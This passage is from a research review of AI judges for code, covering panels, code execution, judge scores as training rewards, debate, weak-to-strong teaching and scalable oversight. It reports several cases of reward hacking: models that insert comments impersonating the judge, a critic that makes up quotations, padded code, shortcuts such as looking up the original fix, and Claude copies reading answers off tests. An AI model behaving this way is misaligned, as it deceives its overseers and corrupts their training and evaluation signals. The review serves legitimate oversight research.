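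Han and Kim tested panels on whole rankings. Five judges each ranked nine chatbots, and the rank correlations with the users' ranking ran from 0.17 to 0.89. A majority vote scored 0.78, below the two best judges. Requiring two judges to agree helped only when one of them was poor. Out of 23 pairs of systems, GPT-6 Luna reached a statistically clear verdict on 14 and matched the users on seven. When Claude Haiku 4.5 also had to agree, seven of the eight remaining verdicts matched the users, but 15 pairs had no verdict. Requiring Haiku and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to agree gained nothing, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one. Without the users' votes, an evaluator could not have told which pair of judges benefited from having to agree.

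Xu, Tan and colleagues propose a framework that gives more weight to judges that respond consistently to differences in quality, instead of counting all judges equally. It estimates those differences from the judges' own verdicts. On Chatbot Arena, weighting raised the rank correlation with human preferences from 0.970 to 0.996. But the framework assumes that the judges' errors are independent after accounting for quality and reliability. If most of the judges share an offset, the framework could treat that offset as quality and give less weight to a judge that lacks it.

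A small set of reliable labels can improve accuracy estimates more than a larger panel of judges can. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), judges checked AI-written feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Letting a minority of judges veto an item worked better than a majority vote. A statistical correction fitted to a few human labels cut the largest error in estimated accuracy to 1.2%, about half that of the best panel.

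### Letting the judge run the code

Running a patch gives the judge evidence that does not depend on how the code looks. In one Django task, a patch called `format()` to shorten a year to two digits. Python has a standard `format()`, but this file defined its own, which expected a date and crashed when it received a number. Running the patch once would have exposed the crash, but a judge reasoning in the usual way assumed the call used the standard function and thought the patch worked (Ugare and Chandra, 2026, *Agentic Code Reasoning*).

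Ugare and Chandra tried to get the same benefit from more careful reading. Their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, could explore the project but not run its code, and had to decide whether each of 200 patches was equivalent to the official fix. It was right 86% of the time in a single step and 87% when it could explore freely. Its accuracy rose to 93% when it also had to trace what each test would do and cite evidence for every claim. However, the judge could read the hidden tests and the official fix, which evaluators often lack when they use a judge. All 200 patches also came from one system, so the experiment cannot show whether careful reading reduces author offsets.

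*SWE-Cycle* (2026) tested a judge that runs tests and builds the software. When this judge disagreed with the benchmark's automatic scripts, human reviewers sided with the judge in 98.6% of 371 cases. But the judge relied on official fixes. Without them, the scores it gave from reading the code rose by 18.4 percentage points, which suggests it became too lenient.

The benefit of running code also depends on which code the judge runs and whether it uses the results. In Farrag's experiment, the agent usually ran its own corrected program instead of the one under review. Farrag also cites a study in which telling two judges that all the tests had passed made no significant difference to their verdicts. Running code also takes setup, and Raghavendra and colleagues note that each task can need its own working environment.

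If the judge writes its own tests, those tests could reintroduce an author offset. A test that expects a particular function name favors models that would choose the same name as the judge, just as an overly strict benchmark test does.

Faros could repeat its audit with a judge that runs code and see whether the 0.19 gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring models' failures shrinks. The judge would have to work without the benchmark's tests, because with them it could reject every failed patch without assessing the code.

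## What reversals mean for overseeing models stronger than the judge

Scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work the supervisor cannot fully check alone. Code is useful for trying out oversight methods because tests can expose a weak judge's mistakes. Research plans, experimental designs and other open-ended projects have no such tests. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal explain that they care most about this harder work but study code and logic puzzles because they can check a judge's labels there.

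Ranking reversals suggest a pessimistic view of oversight because a weaker supervisor could prefer worse work and never find out. Without test results, Faros would have had no way to notice that its judge overrated failed solutions from the model that solved only 16% of tasks.

The same evidence supports a more optimistic view. Researchers can measure a judge's errors on tested code and give the judge help, such as a second model that looks for bugs. A judge that misses a fault on its own may easily confirm it once another model points to the right line. If such help works on code, it may also work on tasks that have no tests.

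How much a judge's mistakes matter depends on how people use its scores. A judge that compares finished models makes the same mistakes from one day to the next, but a new model trained on the judge's scores can adapt to those mistakes.

### When judge scores become a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a scorer gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The scorer often compares a model's answers only with other answers from the same model, so its errors matter differently than in a ranking of models.

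The formula for one common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), shows why. Fetanat (2026), in *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?*, used a version in which the model writes eight answers to each prompt. If answer i receives the reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (s + δ),

where r̄ is the mean of the eight rewards, s is their standard deviation and δ is a small number that prevents division by zero. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

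An author offset that is the same for all of the model's answers cancels out in training, as it does when a judge chooses among one model's patches. It raises every reward and the mean by the same amount, so the advantages don't change. Such an offset can therefore put a model too high in a ranking without harming training.

A preference that varies between the answers does not cancel. Suppose all eight answers are wrong and deserve a score of 0.50, but the judge gives four of them an extra 0.02 because they look more thorough. The mean is then 0.51 and the standard deviation is 0.01. Ignoring δ, the four thorough-looking answers have an advantage of +1 and the others have −1. The advantages would be the same if four answers were right and scored 1 while the other four were wrong and scored 0. When nothing else separates the answers, dividing by the standard deviation gives a small preference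 for style as much weight in training as a difference in correctness.

Tests would give all eight wrong answers a reward of 0, so the model would learn nothing from the group. With the judge's scores as the reward, it learns to look thorough. Faros found no effect of style beyond chance when its judge chose among patches by one model. That is reassuring about the patches models write now, but training can lead a model to write patches unlike any that Faros checked.

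### Coding models trained on judge scores

In *SWE-RM*, Shum, Hui and colleagues (2025) trained models to read the full record of a coding agent's attempt and estimate the chance that it solved the task. They then used these estimates as rewards and checked the results with tests.

Two of their early scorers seemed equally good at picking the best of several attempts at a task, raising the solve rate by 4.7 and 4.5 points. When used as training rewards, however, one gave steady improvement, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed.

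Picking the best attempt depends only on which one scores highest, whereas training uses every score. The scorer that worked had an AUC 0.095 higher, so it was better at ranking solved attempts above failed ones across the whole range. It was also about three times better calibrated, meaning its scores were closer to the real success rates. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a judge that is good at picking the best attempt will also be good for training.

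Shum and colleagues then compared four rewards for the same coding model. The table gives its solve rates after training.

| Reward | SWE-bench Multilingual | SWE-bench Live | Terminal Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests and scorer | 35.7% | 22.4% | 32.5% |
| Scorer only | 33.0% | 20.4% | 31.3% |
| Tests only | 33.3% | 20.0% | 30.0% |
| Badly calibrated scorer | 21.0% | 12.0% | 15.0% |

On SWE-bench Verified, tests and the scorer together reached 54.8%, compared with 51.8% for tests alone. With the scorer alone, progress was faster at first but weaker later.

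The combined reward limits the damage a biased scorer can do. A patch that passes earns 1 plus its score, and a finished patch that fails earns only its score. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a failed patch cannot earn more than a passing one. The scorer only affects the order among passing patches and among failing ones, though a preference for style could still steer training on tasks where every patch fails.

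These results are encouraging for judge rewards, but the scorers had learned from the test results of thousands of earlier attempts. The final scorer and the coding model both started from Qwen3-30B-A3B, so the scorer wasn't a weaker supervisor. In *ExpRL* (2026), rewards from an AI judge also improved a base model's coding, while training on test results still worked especially well.

In *The Verification Horizon* (2026), the Qwen Team trained a model to build web pages, and the model gamed its judges. Judges that worked from screenshots and source code gave higher scores to longer code, so the model wrote longer and longer code. Faros' judge, whose checklist covered scope, had instead marked padding down. The Qwen Team's third judge scored pages by what happened when software clicked and typed in them in a browser. Training on that judge's scores gave better results on held-out tasks, and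 the code stayed about the same length.

Models can game tests as well. The Qwen Team trained a coding model on test results, with and without a monitor that penalized shortcuts such as looking up the original fix. Averaged over three versions of SWE-bench, the unmonitored model passed the tests on 68.8% of tasks and the monitored one on 61.1%. But the monitor's rules flagged many of the unmonitored model's passes, and with flagged passes excluded, the monitored model led 60.5% to 40.2%. Some flagged attempts might have succeeded honestly, but the lead is large enough that the raw test results probably ranked the two models in the wrong order.

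Fetanat trained Qwen2.5-7B on judge scores for code, but the results can't show whether its code improved. Even before this training, two judges credited the model with solving over 95% of the problems, which left almost no room for a gain. The scoring was lenient because a problem counted as solved if the judge accepted any of 32 answers. A judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers would accept at least one of 32 wrong answers about 97% of the time if its errors were independent. Fetanat withheld the trained models' test results after finding faults in the testing software.

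A follow-up shows that such a score can hide badly broken code. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (Fetanat, 2026), a judge-trained model wrote new answers to the same 421 problems. Of these answers, 67% were not valid Python, yet the judge accepted 61% of the invalid ones. The judge accepted at least one of 128 answers on 96% of the problems, but at least one answer passed the tests on only 28%.

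The broken code is not evidence that the model had learned to fool its judge. A model trained on test results broke in the same way, and both models' original answers had almost always been valid, so the cause may be a fault in loading or running the models. The tests were also too strict on many problems, requiring a function name that the prompts left out. A basic syntax check would still have caught the broken code without any tests.

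None of these studies trained a coding model on the scores of a clearly weaker judge and tracked the results with reliable tests. The closest experiment, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), used mathematics problems. It trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on scores from the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, and used the correct answers only to measure the results. The judge could solve about 67% of the problems. The trained model started slightly below that rate and soon exceeded it.

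The model's accuracy peaked at about 73% and then declined while its reward kept rising. The judge also got worse at telling the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or another reviewer. These comments appeared in about 90% of its answers by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all of them by 60% of the way through. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

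We would expect this amplification from the GRPO example, although Kenton and colleagues used a different, proprietary training method. Pairwise judging was more accurate in Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, but it didn't help here because the model gamed it faster.

### Giving a weak judge a critic

In a debate, one AI system argues against another's answer in front of a judge. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this in 2018 as a way for a limited judge to supervise stronger systems. Early results were mixed. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find bugs in model-written code but sometimes invented problems, and a study led by Kenton found little or no benefit from debate when the judge could already see all the relevant information.

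*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on 976 programming-contest problems and 120 ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which ask a model to infer a rule from example grids. A stronger model wrote an answer. A second copy of that model, the critic, agreed or disagreed with the answer and gave reasons. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. The paper compared this with "consultancy", in which the stronger model defends its own answer without a critic.

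They measured the judges with macro-F1. For correct answers, F1 combines the share of accepted answers that are correct with the share of correct answers that the judge accepts. A second F1 does the same for wrong answers and rejections, and macro-F1 is the average. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts everything is right 70% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Solve rates, debater and judge | Gain from debate, in points (95% interval) |
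|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 (10.5 to 17.8) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 63% and 13% | +14.0 (6.1 to 22.7) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 61% and 29% | +15.7 (6.2 to 25.8) |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 (−0.9 to 3.7) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 (−3.4 to 3.1) |

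Debate clearly helped three of the five judges, but only one of the three pairings on code.

In the three successful pairings, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often than under consultancy and rejected correct answers about as often. Accepting fewer wrong answers is the more useful improvement for training, because accepting a wrong answer rewards it. Unlike the other two judges, Opus 4.5 rejected too many correct answers when it saw only the answer. The critic's first message raised its acceptance rate by 33 points for correct answers and 8.5 points for wrong ones.

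One of the programming problems shows how a critic can help. The program receives two numbers, n and s, and must build a rooted tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes add up to s. A node's subtree is the node itself and everything below it. The sum is smallest when every other node hangs directly from the root. The root's subtree then has n nodes and each of the other n − 1 subtrees has one, for a total of 2n − 1. The stronger model's program rejected an input only if s was less than n, so it accepted some impossible inputs.

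Without a critic, the judge retraced the sample inputs and one trivial case, then accepted the program. The critic pointed out the lower limit of 2n − 1 and gave a failing input, n = 3 and s = 3. Three nodes give a sum of at least 5, so no such tree exists. The judge worked out the limit itself, traced the input and rejected the program. It only had to check one claim about the problem, rather than solve the whole problem.

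Most of the critic's effect on the verdicts came from its first message. In the successful pairings, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals from the two sides 94% to 99% of the time.

In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones. The judges also checked less themselves once a critic was involved. Elasky and colleagues reviewed samples of correct verdicts and found that gpt-oss-20B had verified the answer in 82% of them under consultancy but only 31% under debate. The three judges that benefited verified the answer in at least 91% under debate.

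In one case Elasky and colleagues describe, a program worked for every input except 0. The critic identified this bug, but gpt-oss-20B rejected the objection, citing a special case for 0 that was not in the code.

The size of the benefit on code is uncertain. A simpler judge prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3, because the judge then did better under consultancy. With the original prompt, replacing the judge with a model as large as the debaters cut the gain to 3.3 points. But the smaller gain with a larger judge also means a critic can make up for a weaker judge. Qwen3.5-35B had a macro-F1 of 0.66 and Qwen3.5-122B had 0.80 when given only the answer. Both reached 0.85 with the critic's first message.

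Elasky and colleagues had judges label single answers and did not rank models. Better labels would not necessarily give a better ranking, especially if each model's answers are critiqued by a copy of that model. In the first section's example of a yes/no judge, models that solved 60% and 50% of tasks had expected scores of 0.74 and 0.70. If the stronger model's critic lowers the judge's false-accept rate by ten percentage points and the weaker model's critic has no effect, the stronger model's score falls to 0.70 and the two models tie. An evaluator who wants a ranking should probably use the same critic for every model.

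Kenton and colleagues went further and trained the critic. One model learned both to solve problems and to criticize solutions, and the critic gained whatever reward the solver lost. With the critic, the judge kept performing well for much longer. The solver's accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level. Accuracy had peaked at 72.6% with training on the judge's scores alone and reached 77.3% with training on the correct answers, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between the two.

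The critic also learned to exploit the judge. Without a word limit, its critiques grew longer until it won on almost every problem, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. When they weakened the judge, the critic made up quotations and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply helped with the weakened judge but not with the normal one. Rebuttals may therefore matter mainly when the judge is very weak or the critic has learned to bluff.

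A helper can propose tests instead of arguments. In *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026), models proposed tests to help a judge choose the better of two programs. Six of the eight models proposed fewer tests as training went on, which left the judge with less to consider.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

A weak model can also supervise a stronger one by teaching it. In weak-to-strong supervision, the strong model trains on a weaker model's answers, mistakes included, and researchers check whether it ends up better than its teacher. The usual measure is the performance gap recovered:

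PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher).

Here "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak one, and "ceiling" is its performance after learning from correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the student only matches its teacher, and 1 means it reaches the ceiling. If the teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80%, a PGR of 0.47 means the student scores 69.4%.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes an attempt to use AI to find better teaching methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 proposed and ran experiments in which a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters taught one with 4 billion. On chat tasks, two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 in seven days. The Claude copies reached 0.97 after five more days.

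Anthropic then tried the two best methods on mathematics and code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, which was still double the human baseline. The second best had a PGR of 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. The coding task was to predict whether a program was correct, so the experiment is more relevant to training a judge than to training a model to write code.

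The Claude copies also tried to game this task. One found that it could run the programs against tests and read off the answers, and Anthropic disqualified the result. Anthropic found no statistically significant improvement when it used the best method to train Claude Sonnet 4.

The 0.47 can't be compared directly with Kenton and colleagues' 45% because their lower reference point was a strong model trained on the judge's scores, not the weak model's own performance.

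### Letting weaker models set the questions

*SKATE, a Scalable Tournament Eval* (Gould, Mlodozeniec and Brown, 2025) shows how weaker models can rank stronger ones without judging their answers. Models write short programs and challenge each other to predict the output from a list of options. Running the program determines which option is correct.

Four models (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku) each had 50 rounds to write questions. Two stronger models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4, then answered them. The questions distinguished between the two stronger models, and the ranking of all six models stayed about the same when the Sonnet models added their own questions.

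A weak supervisor can help rank stronger models, even with questions it can't answer, if it has a dependable way to check their answers. In another game with all six models, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote no questions that it could answer reliably, but running the code still gave the correct answers.

The experiment involved only two stronger models, both from Anthropic and from different generations, so it provides little evidence about close comparisons. When Gould and colleagues kept a model's questions only if that model could answer them, models tended to do best on their own questions, so a ranking based on one model's questions could favor that model. Predicting a program's output is also a much narrower task than writing a patch, and it would be trivial for a model that can run code.

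### From tested work to untestable work

Researchers run these experiments hoping that what works on code will also work where nobody can check the answers. Anthropic's results suggest caution, because a method that worked well on chat and mathematics did harm on code. All three had answers to measure against, and without those for code, Anthropic could not have known which of its two methods to reject.

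Debate may also work better for code than for other work because a critic can often reduce its objection to one input on which the program fails, as in the tree problem. An objection to a research plan might be true but not serious enough to justify rejecting the plan. Even in pilot debates on mathematics, Elasky and colleagues found that models often reached correct final answers through illogical steps, so showing that a step was wrong did not show that the answer was wrong. They suggest grading the steps against a rubric instead, and leave open whether debate would help with work such as research proposals.

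They also recommend checking two things before relying on debate for a new kind of task: whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers, and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The first check requires reliably labeled answers. Experts could label a small sample of research plans, but if they can't reliably tell good plans from bad ones, their labeling mistakes will make the check unreliable.

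Training raises a similar problem. In Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic, someone who knew the correct answers could have stopped training when accuracy peaked, but a developer who saw only the judge's rewards would have continued because they were still rising. Debate held its accuracy for longer, which makes it more useful for work that can't be tested than its two-point advantage at the peak suggests.

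Researchers sometimes use a stronger judge in place of correct answers. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that models severely gamed judges that did not reason before scoring. When the judges did reason, the models' scores from a stronger reference judge, gpt-oss-120B, rose as well. The answers may have improved, or the models may have found ways to raise both judges' scores without giving better answers. A second judge's scores alone can't show which happened.

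Users provide a different kind of evidence because they see whether the work serves their purpose. The Qwen Team collected about 125,000 records of engineers working with a coding assistant and had an AI judge label the engineers' replies. Excluding opening requests, 3.5% were positive, 20.0% were negative, and the rest were neutral. Training on this feedback improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one. But users can only complain about faults they notice, and a subtle error in a research plan might take years to surface.

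Researchers could use code to evaluate oversight more strictly than they have so far by hiding all test results while they choose the judge's prompt, the critic and when to stop training, then running the tests once at the end. Kenton and colleagues came close to this with mathematics by keeping the correct answers out of the rewards. But their main comparison uses each method's peak accuracy, which they could identify only by using those answers.
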